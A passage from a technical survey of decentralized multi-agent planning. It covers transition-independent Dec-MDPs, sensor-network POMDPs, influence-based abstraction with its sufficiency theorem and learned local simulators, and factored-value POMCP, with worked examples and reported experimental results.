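1. The algorithm solves rover 1's problem at the ends of the range. The shared site is best at $x=0$ and the private one at $x=1$.
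2. It finds where the two lines cross, at $x=2/3$, and solves the problem there. No third policy does better, so the coverage set is complete.
3. It computes rover 2's best response to each policy in the set. If rover 1 takes the shared site, rover 2 should take its private site, for a total of 11. If rover 1 takes its private site, rover 2 should take the shared one, for a total of 10.

The algorithm returns the first pair. Planning for the rovers separately would send both to the shared site, for a total value of 9. A method that improved one rover's policy at a time could get stuck at a pair with a value of 10, which is also an equilibrium. The algorithm avoids this because its coverage set contains a best response to every policy of rover 2, including the optimal one.

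With more interactions, the lines become planes in more dimensions, and the number of crossing points grows exponentially. Becker and colleagues tested the algorithm on 200 random problems with two rovers and five sites each. They skipped problems with more than 600 policies in the coverage set. The last two columns show averages over the problems they solved.

| Shared sites | Problems solved | Policies in the coverage set | Further MDPs solved to prove the set complete |
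|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 100% | 59 | 282 |
| 3 | 79% | 217 | 6,549 |
| 4 | 76% | 230 | 52,468 |

With four shared sites, the running time ranged from 1.5 seconds to about four hours. Most of the work went into proving that no policy was missing. After checking 1,000 of an average of 18 million crossing points, the algorithm had found the optimal joint policy in 88% of the four-site problems and was within 1% of the optimum in the rest. A user who doesn't need a proof of optimality could stop it early.

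For larger teams, the number of dimensions in an agent's calculation depends on how many interactions the agent takes part in, not on the size of the team. The planner must still search through combinations of policies from several agents' coverage sets.

*Scaling Up Decentralized MDPs Through Heuristic Search* (2012) points out that storing all the candidate policies takes a lot of memory. Petrik and Zilberstein rewrote the problem as a bilinear program, whose objective is linear in each agent's policy when the other's is fixed. This let them use general optimisation methods.

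### Networks of sensors

Rovers that see their own states exactly are a special case. Nair, Varakantham and colleagues (2005), in *Networked Distributed POMDPs*, introduced a model for agents with noisy observations and many neighbours, the network-distributed POMDP (ND-POMDP). It has a local state for each agent and an unaffectable state $s_u$, which no agent can influence. The rewards are local terms $R_e$, each involving a small group of agents $e$. Transitions satisfy

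$$\Pr(s'\mid s,a)=\Pr(s_u'\mid s_u)\prod_i\Pr(s_i'\mid s_i,s_u,a_i),$$

and each agent's observation depends only on its own action, its own new state and the new unaffectable state.

The standard example is a sensor network that tracks moving targets. At each step, a sensor can scan in one of four directions or switch off to save energy. The team earns a reward only if two neighbouring sensors scan a target's location at the same time. The targets' positions form the unaffectable state, since the sensors' actions don't affect how the targets move. A sensor may miss a target or report one that isn't there.

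The value of a joint policy is a sum of terms that each depend on the policies of one group:

$$V(\pi)=\sum_e V_e(\pi_e)$$

This property is called locality of interaction. If a sensor changes its whole policy, only the terms for its own groups change. The proof uses the same induction as for separate agents, but applies it to a group together with the unaffectable state $s_u$. Tracing a term backwards through time adds no agents, because a sensor's state depends only on its own previous state and action and on $s_u$. The interaction graph is therefore the same at every step.

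The sensors' observations are usually correlated, since two sensors that scan the same target tend to detect it together. The sum is still exact because every term's scope includes the unaffectable state. However, many independent targets would make every local calculation large.

Nair and colleagues proposed a distributed local search and an exact method, the global optimal algorithm (GOA), which applies variable elimination to whole policies. A sensor with three actions and two observations has 2,187 policies for three steps, so three such sensors have about 10 billion joint policies. If the sensors form a chain, GOA finds each outer sensor's best response to every policy of the middle one, which takes about 9.6 million evaluations. Elimination here works for the whole horizon and not just the last step, but it still enumerates every policy of each sensor.

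### Searching with a guarantee

*Letting loose a SPIDER on a network of POMDPs* (Varakantham, Marecki and colleagues, 2007) presents SPIDER, a planner designed to avoid evaluating most of these policies. It arranges the sensors in a tree, with well-connected sensors near the top, and chooses policies from the top down. For each policy of a sensor, it computes an upper bound on the team's value by assuming that the sensors further down can see the whole state. As in multi-agent A*, these bounds determine which policies it explores first and which it discards. Separate branches of the tree don't interact once the policies above them are fixed, so SPIDER can search them independently.

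A refinement groups policies that start with the same actions and computes one optimistic bound for the group. If this bound is too low, SPIDER can discard the whole group without losing the optimum.

Varakantham and colleagues also give two ways to trade value for speed:

- VAX discards a policy if its bound is less than $\varepsilon$ above the best value found. The final plan is at most $\rho\varepsilon$ below the optimum, where $\rho$ is the number of sensors at the ends of the tree's branches.
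- PAX discards a policy if $\delta$ percent of its bound is below the best value found. For positive values, the final plan earns at least $\delta$ percent of the optimum.

For example, suppose the best plan so far is worth 234 and another policy has a bound of 238. The exact search has to explore that policy. VAX with $\varepsilon=5$ can discard it because 238 is less than 234 + 5, and PAX with $\delta=98$ can discard it because 98% of 238 is about 233, which is less than 234.

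In tests with three-step plans, exact SPIDER with grouped policies was 230 times faster than GOA on a chain of three sensors and 58 times faster on a chain of four. GOA didn't finish within 10,000 seconds on stars of four or five sensors. On the five-sensor star, VAX was 15 times faster than exact SPIDER, and PAX was 8 times faster. The approximate plans lost less than 20% of the optimal value, or of an upper bound on it for one network that the exact planners couldn't solve.

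The results were sometimes much better than guaranteed. For four-step plans on the three-sensor chain, lowering PAX's guarantee from 70% to 30% made it 170 times faster, and the plan was just as good, though a user would not know in advance that it would be.

### Occupancy states that separate

Marecki, Gupta and colleagues (2008), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, noted that planners for such networks had handled at most five agents. Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues (2014), in *Exploiting Separability in Multiagent Planning with Continuous-State MDPs*, found exact solutions to problems with up to 15 sensors by adapting a planner that searches over occupancy states.

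For an ND-POMDP, the planner needs only the marginal distribution $\sigma_e$ over the states and histories of each group. With $s_e$ now including the unaffectable state, the update is

$$\sigma_e'\big(s_e',(\theta_e,a_e,o_e)\big)=\Pr(o_e\mid a_e,s_e')\sum_{s_e}\Pr(s_e'\mid s_e,a_e)\,\sigma_e(s_e,\theta_e).$$

The right-hand side involves no other group, so the planner doesn't need to build the full occupancy state. At the fifth step, a sensor with two possible observations has 16 observation histories. Fifteen sensors have about $10^{18}$ joint histories, while a pair of them has 256. This simplification doesn't work in the firefighting problem, where spreading fires link the groups.

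The groups still overlap, so the planner can't choose their actions separately. At each step it solves a constraint optimisation problem to find decision rules that are consistent across the groups.

Dibangoye and colleagues' planner found optimal seven-step plans for one 15-sensor network in 104 seconds. The general version, which doesn't use locality, ran out of memory on the networks with 11 and 15 sensors. On a seven-sensor network with seven steps, their planner took 40 seconds and the general version took 163.

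They also compared the exact planner with two approximate ones. On the same seven-sensor problem, the optimal plan was worth about 1,083. Constraint-based dynamic programming found a plan worth 507.5 in eight seconds, and FANS, by Marecki and colleagues, found one worth 376.8 in about 900 seconds. Constraint-based dynamic programming considered only five distributions over states and might have done better with more. It could also plan for ten steps, while the exact planner could plan for at most eight on this network within the 1,000-second time limit. Locality makes planning for large teams manageable, but the number of histories still limits the planning horizon.

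### Which restrictions make the worst case easier

Goldman and Zilberstein prove that Dec-MDPs with independent transitions and observations are NP-complete, whereas Dec-MDPs in general are NEXP-complete. The problem is in NP because a joint policy can be written down and evaluated in polynomial time. It is still NP-hard because of the joint reward. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis had already shown NP-hardness for a problem in which two agents each see a random number and choose an action, and their joint reward depends on both numbers and both actions. Neither agent affects the other, but they must coordinate which action each will take for every number it might see.

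A simpler reward can make planning easier still. Goldman and Zilberstein show that if the team has a single goal state and all actions have the same cost, each robot can take the lowest-cost route to its own part of the goal, which can be computed in polynomial time. The same method works with several possible goals if no robot would ever benefit from switching goals on the way. Without independent transitions and observations, the problem remains NEXP-complete even when the team has a goal.

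Allen and Zilberstein found that slightly weaker kinds of independence mostly don't help. In one class they studied, agents have separate rewards, but the result of an agent's action may depend on whether another agent has completed some task. In another, agents affect each other only by changing which actions are available. Their example is two people who act independently except that they share a rowboat. If one rows across the stream, the other can no longer do so.

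Both classes are NEXP-complete, even if every agent observes its own local state. The proofs use the same tiling puzzle as the proof for general Dec-POMDPs. One agent's answer affects the other's state or available actions, and this effect later determines a local reward, so the agents can check whether their answers are consistent without a joint reward.

| What links the agents of a Dec-MDP | Worst-case complexity |
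|---|---|
| Nothing, with additive rewards | P-complete |
| One shared goal, with equally costly actions | P-complete |
| A joint reward | NP-complete |
| Events that change the results of others' actions, with their number at most logarithmic in the number of states | in NP |
| The same, with a number proportional to the number of states | NEXP-complete |
| Effects on which actions are available to others | NEXP-complete |
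| Unrestricted transitions and observations, with separate rewards | NEXP-complete |

The fourth row shows that a problem with a few dependencies isn't necessarily as hard as the general case. The coverage-set algorithm for such problems takes time exponential in the number of dependencies, so it is practical only when there are very few.

These results don't cover agents with noisy observations of their own states. Goldman and Zilberstein conjecture that such agents need their whole observation histories even if their transitions and observations are independent, and they leave the complexity open. Dibangoye and colleagues describe ND-POMDPs as NEXP-complete. The two statements are compatible because ND-POMDPs also allow a shared state that no agent can affect, which Goldman and Zilberstein exclude.

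### Two robots carrying a chair

None of these models can describe in detail how two robots carry a chair. When one robot steps forward, it pulls the other along, which violates transition independence. The second robot also feels the pull, which violates observation independence. Independence also fails for robots that pass through a narrow doorway or hand each other tools, and for firefighters whose fires can spread. This is a serious limitation, since such tasks are a common reason to use a team.

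A coarser model sometimes avoids the problem. Becker and colleagues describe drones that share airspace divided into mile-wide map squares, so two drones can occupy one square without getting in each other's way. A designer could likewise treat "carry the chair" as one action and reward the team if both robots choose it at the same time. But if only one robot turns up, it will notice that the chair doesn't move. The model has to leave out that observation, so its policies can't make the waiting robot do something else in response.

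Independence between groups is a more realistic assumption than independence between individual agents. The separation proof also works if each pair of robots is treated as one agent, provided that no pair affects another and the rewards are additive over pairs. A company with 20 robots working in fixed pairs, each pair in a different building, could solve ten separate two-robot problems. Each problem may still be hard, but its difficulty doesn't grow with the number of pairs. This doesn't help if the robots change partners or share a corridor, because even weak links can then connect the whole team.

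## Summarising the rest of the system by its influence on one agent

Robots that carry a chair together or share a corridor affect one another, so a planner cannot solve their problems separately. But it may be able to plan for one robot without fully modelling the others. In an example by Oliehoek and colleagues, a waiter needs to know how long the cook will take, but not how the cook prepares the food.

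Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling turned this idea into an exact method in *Influence-Based Abstraction for Multiagent Systems* (2012). The method takes the policies of all agents but one as given and builds a small POMDP for the remaining agent, whose solution is a best response in the full problem. It applies to teams and to agents with separate rewards.

### Building a local model

In the House Search problem, two robots look for a lost object. At each step, a robot stays where it is or tries to move to a neighbouring room. Moving uses energy and may fail. A robot in the same room as the object detects it with some probability. Detection switches on a variable called "found", which both robots can see, and gives them a reward. Until then, they receive a penalty at every step. The object stays still or moves in a way that doesn't depend on the robots. In the simplest version, "found" depends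 on where the robots and the object were one step earlier.

A planner builds the local model for robot 2 in six steps.

1. Fix robot 1's policy. Robot 2 now faces a POMDP, but the hidden state includes robot 1's location and its whole history.
2. Choose the local variables. These must include every state variable that directly affects robot 2's observations or reward, which here means its own location and "found". The planner also includes the object's location.
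3. Find the influence sources, which are the outside variables and actions that directly affect a local variable. The only source here is robot 1's location, which affects "found".
4. Work out which part of the local history helps to predict the sources.
5. Compute the probability distribution of the sources for every step and every possible relevant history. These distributions are the influence on robot 2.
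6. Build a POMDP whose state consists of the local variables and the relevant history, and solve it with any POMDP method.

The history matters because a failed search is evidence about where the other robot is. Suppose the object is in the kitchen, and robot 1's policy is to pick the kitchen or the study at random and stay there. A robot in the right room detects the object with probability 0.8 at each step. At first, robot 1 is in the kitchen with probability 0.5, so it finds the object with probability 0.4. If robot 2 is elsewhere and the object is still missing after this attempt, the probability that robot 1 is in the kitchen falls to

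$$\frac{0.5\times0.2}{0.5\times0.2+0.5}=\frac16,$$

and its chance of success at the next attempt is only about 0.13. If the object is in the bedroom instead, the failure reveals nothing about robot 1, and the probability that it is in the kitchen stays at 0.5.

Let $x$ be the local variables, $u$ the sources, $D$ the relevant history and $I(u\mid D)$ the influence. The planner replaces the original table for "found" with an average over the sources:

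$$\Pr(x'\mid x,D,a_i)=\sum_u \Pr(x'\mid x,a_i,u)\,I(u\mid D)$$

The new table no longer refers to robot 1. If several local variables depend on the same source, the planner has to average their tables jointly, because separate averages would lose the correlation between the variables. For example, robot 1's location might affect both "found" and whether a door is open.

The relevant history may include hidden variables. Robot 2 doesn't know where the object is, so it keeps a belief over the object's location, as in any other POMDP.

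### Deciding what to remember

The planner can read a sufficient $D$ off the graph of the problem, drawn out over all time steps. It looks for a set of local variables that d-separates the sources from the rest of what the agent knows. D-separation is a test on the arrows of a graph, and passing it guarantees conditional independence. If $\theta_i$ is the agent's own history, then

$$\Pr(u\mid x,\theta_i,D)=\Pr(u\mid D)=I(u\mid D).$$

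In House Search, the test selects the past values of "found", the object's location and robot 2's location. Robot 2's location is included because both robots' locations are parents of "found".

An agent may need less memory than the graph indicates. Suppose the two robots' chances of detecting the object are independent. While the object is missing, both robots have failed to detect it, and the probability of this is a product with one factor for each robot. Given the object's location, robot 2's past route therefore provides no information about robot 1's. This independence depends on the numbers in the table for "found", so the arrows alone don't show it. Algorithms can find a smallest separating set efficiently, but Oliehoek and colleagues note that compressing the history further usually takes a human designer.

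### Why the small model loses nothing

The sufficiency theorem applies to any problem with a finite horizon and any fixed policies $\pi_{-i}$ of the other agents. It states that the best value in the local model equals the value of a best response in the full problem:

$$V_i\big(I_{\to i}(\pi_{-i})\big)=V_i(\pi_{-i})$$

The 2012 paper sketches the proof, and the later paper on influence gives it in full. It starts from the belief that the agent would need in the full problem, which covers the local variables $x$, the outside variables $y$ and the other agents' histories $\theta_{-i}$. This belief splits into two factors:

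$$\Pr(x,y,\theta_{-i}\mid\theta_i)=\sum_D \Pr(x,D\mid\theta_i)\;\Pr(y,\theta_{-i}\mid x,D,\theta_i)$$

The first factor is the belief that the agent keeps in the local model. The second contains everything the planner wants to drop. The next local state depends on this second factor only through the sources $u$, and by d-separation their distribution doesn't depend on $x$ or $\theta_i$ once $D$ is given. Summing out everything else leaves

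$$\Pr(x,x'\mid\theta_i,a_i)=\sum_D \Pr(x,D\mid\theta_i)\sum_u \Pr(x'\mid x,a_i,u)\,I(u\mid D),$$

which is exactly what the local model predicts.

The rest follows by working backwards in time. The reward depends only on $x$, $a_i$ and $x'$, so the expected reward after every history is the same in both models, and the values at the last step agree. The agent's next observation depends only on $a_i$ and $x'$, so its probability is the same in both models. If the values agree at step $t+1$, the value of each action at step $t$ is the same in both models, because it is the expected reward plus the average of those later values. The best actions are therefore the same.

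The theorem also holds when some arrows connect variables within the same time step, so the modeller can add summary variables. For example, if a driver's delay depends on how many others choose the same road, a variable for that number can replace the other drivers' separate actions.

Every factored problem has a local form, but in the worst case the local model contains the whole problem. A team reward can easily cause this. In the firefighting problem, every house counts towards the shared reward, so a local model for one firefighter would have to include the whole street. In House Search, Oliehoek and colleagues avoid this by giving each robot its own reward.

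### Which variables can go, and at what cost

The theorem allows the planner to drop hidden state variables, but generally not observations. In the single-agent tiger problem, an agent that ignored the growls would always believe the tiger was equally likely to be behind either door, so opening one would never be worth the risk. A local model therefore keeps every observation the agent receives, and its solver still has to plan for all of them.

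Dropping state variables can also increase the number of states, because the model has to include more history. Oliehoek and colleagues give formulas for House Search, and the table applies them to a house with ten rooms. The simplified versions assume that the object doesn't move, that the robots start in known rooms and that their four moves never fail. In both versions, robot 1 always sees its own location and whether the object has been found.

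| Step | Full model | Local model | Full model, simplified | Local model, simplified |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 160,000 | 40,000 | 24,000 | 120 |
| 2 | 12.8 million | 8 million | 128,000 | 640 |
| 3 | 1.02 billion | 1.6 billion | 640,000 | 3,200 |
| 4 | 81.9 billion | 320 billion | 3.07 million | 15,360 |

Without the simplifications, the local model is larger than the full model from the third step on. The simplifications make it 200 times smaller than the full model, but this overstates the gain because the full model's 3.07 million states include impossible ones. Robot 1's history already determines where it is and whether the object has been found, and leaving out the states that contradict that history reduces the count to 153,600. If the robots detect the object independently, robot 2 can forget its route, and the local model can shrink further, to 200 states at every step.

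In a second example with a more favourable structure, a rover crosses a planet, and a satellite may send it a route plan that makes its moves more reliable. The satellite's decision depends on its battery, but the rover only needs to predict whether a plan will arrive. The rover keeps a plan once it has one, so the only relevant history is when the plan arrived, if it has. With 100 locations and ten battery levels that the satellite can read exactly, at step 4 the full model has 320 million states and the local model has 600.

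The planner still has to compute the influence. For the satellite, this means tracking every combination of battery level and history, and there are 1.6 million of these at step 4. This is fewer than 320 million because the combinations no longer include rover locations, but the number grows exponentially with time. In less favourable problems, the planner must also store a separate distribution for every relevant history. Computing and storing the exact influence can then be as hard as solving the original problem.

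Calculating the influence takes much less computation if the other agent follows a simple policy. If the satellite's policy has only $K$ memory states, the planner needs to track $10K$ combinations of battery level and memory state, however long the horizon. The computation is also easier to justify if the planner can reuse the influence, for instance to replan for the rover after the rover's rewards change.

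### Best responses and team optima

If each agent's policy is optimal in its local model, given the influence of the others, the theorem implies that their joint policy is a Nash equilibrium of the full game. Self-interested agents generally can't aim for more than this. Such agents may not reveal their policies, and the 2012 paper suggests that an agent could then estimate the others' influence directly from experience, without first working out their policies.

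For a team, a planner can compute best responses to the shared reward for one agent after another. Each change of policy raises the team's value, and there are finitely many deterministic policies, so the process ends in an equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one. Suppose two agents each choose A or B, and the team earns 10 if both choose A, 5 if both choose B and 0 otherwise. If both start with B, the planner stops at 5, even though it computes every best response exactly. If the agents have opposed interests, such as when one wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to differ, they can keep switching forever.

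### Searching over influences

A planner can find the team's optimum by searching over the influences that agents have on each other. Suppose a satellite can send its plan to a rover at step 1, at step 2 or never. If it sends the plan at step 1, the satellite loses 3 points from other work and the rover gains 6. If it sends the plan at step 2, the satellite loses 1 and the rover gains 5. A satellite that maximised only its own reward would therefore never send the plan. To find the team's optimum, the satellite computes its best policy for each option among those that send the plan at that time, and the rover computes its best policy given that the plan will arrive then. Compared with never sending the plan, the team gains 3 points at step 1 and 4 at step 2, so it should choose step 2.

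More generally, let $I$ describe the influences among all the agents, and let $\Pi_i(I)$ be the policies of agent $i$ that have the effects on the others that $I$ specifies. If the team's reward is a sum of local rewards, then

$$\max_\pi V(\pi)=\max_I\sum_i\;\max_{\pi_i\in\Pi_i(I)}V_i(\pi_i,I_{\to i}).$$

This is exact because every joint policy produces one particular $I$, and once $I$ is fixed the agents can optimise separately. The restriction to $\Pi_i(I)$ ensures that the satellite's policy produces $I$. In the game with A and B, the search would evaluate the case where both agents choose A and find its value of 10.

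The search saves work if many policies have the same influence. With ten battery readings and two actions, a satellite has $2^{111}$, or about $10^{33}$, deterministic policies for three steps. These policies affect the rover only through three numbers, the probabilities that the satellite sends a plan at each step if it hasn't already sent one. In the game with A and B, by contrast, each agent's influence is its action, so there are as many influences as policies and the search saves no work.

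*Influence-Based Policy Abstraction for Weakly-Coupled Dec-POMDPs* (Witwicki and Durfee, 2010) developed such a search for transition-decoupled POMDPs. In these models, each agent has a local state that may share some variables with those of other agents. At most one agent may directly affect each variable, through its action or its private variables, and no arrows connect private and shared variables within a time step. The satellite and the rover fit this description, but House Search doesn't because both robots affect "found". The modeller has to split that variable into "found by robot 1" and "found by robot 2".

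Witwicki and Durfee gave methods for finding optimal and approximately optimal joint policies. In initial experiments on several common types of dependence between agents, these methods had computational advantages over the best existing searches for optimal policies. Witwicki, Oliehoek and Kaelbling then combined influence search with upper bounds that let the planner discard unpromising options early, as in multi-agent A*. According to Oliehoek and colleagues, this reduced computation by orders of magnitude compared with searching joint policies. They describe extending this approach to general factored Dec-POMDPs as an open problem.

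The coverage-set algorithm for Mars rovers is also a form of influence search, since one rover's policy affects the other's problem only through the probabilities of a few events. Oliehoek and colleagues argue that the algorithm could be extended to rovers that only partially observe their own states. They also derive a compact influence for sensor networks. Given the history of the targets, the influence on a sensor is a product of one factor per neighbour, each describing that neighbour's state and action. If agents are fully independent and have separate rewards, only one influence is possible, so no search is needed.

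### Predicting the influence approximately

If the exact influence is too expensive, a planner can estimate it. It runs a simulation of the whole system, records the relevant histories and the sources, and trains a neural network to predict one from the other. Congeduti, Mey and Oliehoek (2020), in *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction*, worked out how much value an agent can lose by planning with such a prediction $\hat I$. Their analysis assumes that the agent sees all its local variables. If $|R|$ is the largest absolute reward in one step and $h$ the horizon, the loss is at most

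$$2h^2|R|\,\max_{t,D}\big\|I^t(\cdot\mid D)-\hat I^t(\cdot\mid D)\big\|_1 .$$

The norm adds up the absolute errors in the probabilities. The proof uses a known result for MDPs with inaccurate transitions to bound the loss in terms of the error in the local transition probabilities. This error is no larger than the error in the influence, because the local model averages over the sources. The factor $h^2$ appears because the model can be wrong at any of the $h$ steps, and each mistake can affect the rewards at all later steps.

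The bound is often loose. Over ten steps with rewards between −1 and 1, the values of two policies can differ by at most 20, and the bound already reaches 20 when the error is 0.1. For a source with two values, an error of 0.1 means each probability is off by 0.05. In the kitchen example, a predictor that stayed at 0.5 after the failed search would have an error of 2/3.

The bound also applies to equilibria. If every agent's policy is optimal in a local model whose influence error is at most $\epsilon$, no agent can gain more than $2h^2|R|\epsilon$ by changing its policy. This condition is hard to check in practice because the bound uses the worst error over all histories. Congeduti and colleagues give a sample-based version, but it needs enough data for every possible relevant history, and the number of such histories can grow exponentially with time.

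A second form of the bound replaces the norm with $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(I\,\|\,\hat I)}$. Neural networks for prediction usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, which differs from the KL divergence only by a constant, so ordinary training also reduces the KL divergence, though on average rather than in the worst case. Congeduti and colleagues therefore tested whether the average error is a useful guide to the agent's reward on a rover problem, a network of four traffic intersections and a two-agent firefighting problem. In all three, the reward rose as the prediction error fell during training. On the rover problem, the policy was close to optimal after six passes through the training data.

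A planner can also deliberately assume the most favourable influence instead of the most likely one. *Influence-Optimistic Local Values for Multiagent Planning* (Oliehoek, Spaan and Witwicki, 2015) shows that the resulting local values give upper bounds on what a team can achieve.

### Local simulators for one learning agent

A learned influence is particularly useful in reinforcement learning, where an agent improves its policy by trial and error and may need millions of simulated steps. Simulating a single intersection to train one traffic light is much faster than simulating the whole city, but it requires predicting when cars will arrive from the rest of the city.

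Suau, He and colleagues (2022), in *Influence-Augmented Local Simulators*, combined a local simulator with a neural network that predicts the sources. They tested it on two tasks:

- In a network of 25 intersections, the agent controls one set of traffic lights and tries to maximise the average speed of the cars nearby. The sources are four yes-or-no variables, one for each incoming lane, which record whether a car is about to enter.
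- In a warehouse with 36 robots, the agent is a robot that collects items from the shelves around its own square region. Its neighbours can take items from the shelves they share with it, so the sources are the locations of the four neighbouring robots.

After two million training steps, agents trained in the local simulator earned about as much reward as agents trained in the full one, and their training took about a third of the time. An untrained predictor gave much worse results on the traffic task. In the warehouse it still produced reasonable policies, because a robot can learn how to fetch items even if they disappear at the wrong rate.

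The choice of relevant history also matters for learned predictors, because they train on data from an initial policy and may pick up patterns that vanish once the agent changes its behaviour. On the traffic task, Suau and colleagues therefore gave the predictor only the positions of cars in the incoming lanes and left out the state of the traffic lights. They prove that a d-separating set avoids the problem in principle, since the correct prediction given that set is the same whatever policy the agent adopts.

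If the agent bases its actions only on the last $k$ steps, then under a mild condition the predictor needs only those steps too. Suau and colleagues tested this in a warehouse where items vanished after exactly eight steps. A predictor with memory reproduced this timing perfectly, but it increased reward only for agents that also had memory.

### Many agents learning at once

When all the agents learn at the same time, the influence on each one keeps changing. Suau, He and colleagues (2022), in *Distributed Influence-Augmented Local Simulators for Parallel MARL in Large Networked Systems*, gave every agent its own local simulator and ran the simulators in parallel. From time to time, they ran the full simulator with the current policies and retrained the predictors on the new data.

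The experiments used up to 100 agents on versions of the traffic and warehouse tasks, with four million training steps. Training 100 traffic lights with the new method took less than six hours, including the time to collect data and train the predictors. With the full simulator, it would have taken more than ten days, about 40 times as long. The ten days are a projection, because the computer cluster stopped every run after a week.

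The agents trained in local simulators also tended to collect more reward. Those that learned together in the full simulator often got stuck with poor policies, and the gap was larger in the warehouse, where the robots affect one another more strongly. Agents in the full simulator may do worse because they constantly adapt to policies that the others are about to abandon. In a local simulator, the behaviour of the outside world stays fixed until the next retraining. Keeping it fixed doesn't guarantee an equilibrium, let alone the best joint policy.

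How often the predictors needed retraining depended on the task. With 25 traffic lights, results suffered if the predictors went more than a million steps without an update. With 25 warehouse robots, predictors trained only once, at the start, were highly inaccurate by the end of training, yet the robots performed as well as those whose predictors were retrained every 500,000 or one million steps. Retraining every 100,000 steps made the results worse. Suau and colleagues help to explain this by proving that the optimal policy doesn't change if the best action is better than the second best by more than twice the largest error in value that the outdated influence can cause.

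The method suits systems such as roads, water networks and telecommunications, whose regions interact through a few known variables. The designer has to identify these variables and needs an accurate simulator of each region. A simulator of the whole system is still needed to produce training data, though it runs for far fewer steps. On the traffic task, each update of the predictors used 80,000 samples from this global simulator, compared with the four million steps the agents spent in their local simulators.

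## Approximating the joint value by a sum of local values

Agents that share their observations can choose their actions together, but then they have to compare joint actions. Ten agents with three actions each have 59,049 of these. Many planners for such teams assume that the value of a joint action is close to a sum of terms for small groups of agents:

$$Q(\theta,a)\approx\sum_e Q_e(\theta,a_e)$$

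Here $\theta$ is the shared history and $a_e$ denotes the actions of group $e$. In the coordination graph, each agent is a node and each group is an edge. If the sum is always within $\delta$ of the joint value, the joint action with the largest sum has a value within $2\delta$ of the best joint action's value.

### Where the assumption comes from

In *Computing Factored Value Functions for Policies in Structured MDPs* (1999), Koller and Parr approximated the value of a fully observed MDP by a weighted sum of simple functions, $V(x)\approx\sum_k w_k g_k(x_k)$. The designer chooses the functions $g_k$, each of which depends on a few state variables, and the planner only has to find the weights. Guestrin, Koller and Parr extended this to teams in *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs* (2001). Looking one step ahead from such a value function gives

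$$Q(x,a)\approx\sum_e R_e(x_e,a_e)+\gamma\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{E}\big[g_k(x_k')\mid x,a\big].$$

In the street of houses, if every $g_k$ depends on one house, each term of $Q$ involves at most three houses and two agents. The terms don't grow with each further step back in time, as exact terms would, because the planner approximates the value with the same small functions at every step. This approximation loses anything those functions cannot express, such as the extra danger of two large fires side by side.

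Hidden state adds another source of error. In *Scalable Planning and Learning for Multiagent POMDPs*, Amato and Oliehoek (2014) point out that sharing observations lets each agent's action depend on what every other agent has seen. This can link groups whose values would otherwise separate, as in a sensor network.

### A payoff matrix that defeats individual terms

The smallest groups are single agents. The table shows a game in which two agents each choose A, B or C and receive a shared payoff. The numbers in brackets are the values of the sum $Q_1(a_1)+Q_2(a_2)$ that approximates the payoffs with the least squared error, weighting all nine joint actions equally.

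| Agent 1 | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 8 (−6.2) | −12 (−4.9) | −12 (−4.9) |
| B | −12 (−4.9) | 0 (−3.6) | 0 (−3.6) |
| C | −12 (−4.9) | 0 (−3.6) | 0 (−3.6) |

The approximation ranks the best joint action, (A, A), last because A's average payoff is −5.3, compared with −4 for B or C. The individual terms can represent these averages, but not the fact that A is good only when both agents choose it. A planner that uses the approximation therefore picks B or C for each agent and gets 0 instead of 8.

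The result also depends on how often the planner tries each action. If each agent independently tries A with probability $p$, the average payoff of A is $20p-12$ and that of B is $-12p$, so the fit ranks A above B only when $p$ exceeds 3/8. Uniform sampling gives $p=1/3$, slightly below this threshold. A planner that then favours the actions with higher estimates will try A less often and move further from the right answer.

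An edge between the two agents solves the problem, because the term $Q_{12}(a_1,a_2)$ has nine entries and can reproduce the whole table. In a team of ten such agents, terms for all 45 pairs need 405 numbers, while the full joint table needs 59,049. Pairs are not always enough. If three agents must attack a target at the same moment, the graph may need a group containing all three.

### Searching a tree with local statistics

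Amato and Oliehoek built this approximation into POMCP, a planner Silver and Veness introduced in 2010. POMCP plans online, searching for the next action while the team is operating instead of computing a complete policy in advance. It simulates many possible futures and stores the results in a tree whose branches are joint actions and joint observations.

Large teams cause two problems for POMCP. It has to try every joint action several times at each node, and its tree branches on every joint observation. If the search has rarely simulated the joint observation the team receives, few sampled states remain to represent the new belief. If none remain, the planner has to start again from the initial belief or fall back on a simple policy, such as acting at random.

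The new planner, factored-value POMCP, comes in two versions. The version with factored statistics keeps the tree but stores results for each group's local actions. Each simulation works as follows:

1. The planner draws a state from the current belief.
2. At each node, it chooses the joint action with the largest sum of optimistic local values,

$$\sum_e\left[Q_e(\theta,a_e)+c\sqrt{\frac{\log(N(\theta)+1)}{N(\theta,a_e)}}\right].$$

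3. It simulates the next state, the reward and the joint observation, and moves to the matching node.
4. When it reaches a history that is not yet in the tree, it adds a node and finishes the simulation with random actions.
5. For every node on the path, it updates the average return of the local actions that the groups took there.

$N(\theta)$ counts the visits to a node, and $N(\theta,a_e)$ counts how often group $e$ took local action $a_e$ there. The square-root term is an exploration bonus that favours actions the planner has rarely tried. Variable elimination finds the maximum in step 2. When the simulations end, the team takes the joint action with the largest sum of local values, leaving out the bonus. Each agent can run the same planner with the same random numbers, so they all reach the same joint action without a central computer.

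With ten firefighters in a line, three actions each, and one group for each pair of neighbours, a node stores average returns for 81 local actions instead of 59,049 joint ones, but the tree still branches on 1,024 joint observations.

The version with factored trees removes that branching as well. It builds a separate tree for each group, containing only that group's actions and observations. A pair of firefighters has nine joint actions and four joint observations, so each action–observation step has 36 possible outcomes instead of about 60 million. The planner therefore revisits nodes far more often. However, two situations that look alike to a group share a node even if the other agents' observations differ between them.

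### How the local estimates can mislead

For each local action, factored-value POMCP averages the whole team's return over the simulations in which the group took that action. Amato and Oliehoek call each average an expert, and the planner adds up the experts' estimates rather than fitting the best possible sum. A running average takes little computation to update, and the planner uses the number of simulations in it to calculate the exploration bonus.

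The weakness is double counting, since each expert's average includes the rewards of all the other groups. Suppose the true value of a joint action is exactly $\sum_e Q_e(a_e)$ and the simulated returns add only random noise with mean zero. Amato and Oliehoek prove that the sum of the experts converges to $Q(a)+B(a)$, where the bias is

$$B(a)=\sum_e\sum_{e'\neq e}\sum_{a_{e'\setminus e}}\pi\big(a_{e'\setminus e}\mid a_e\big)\,Q_{e'}\big(a_{e'\setminus e},a_{e'\cap e}\big).$$

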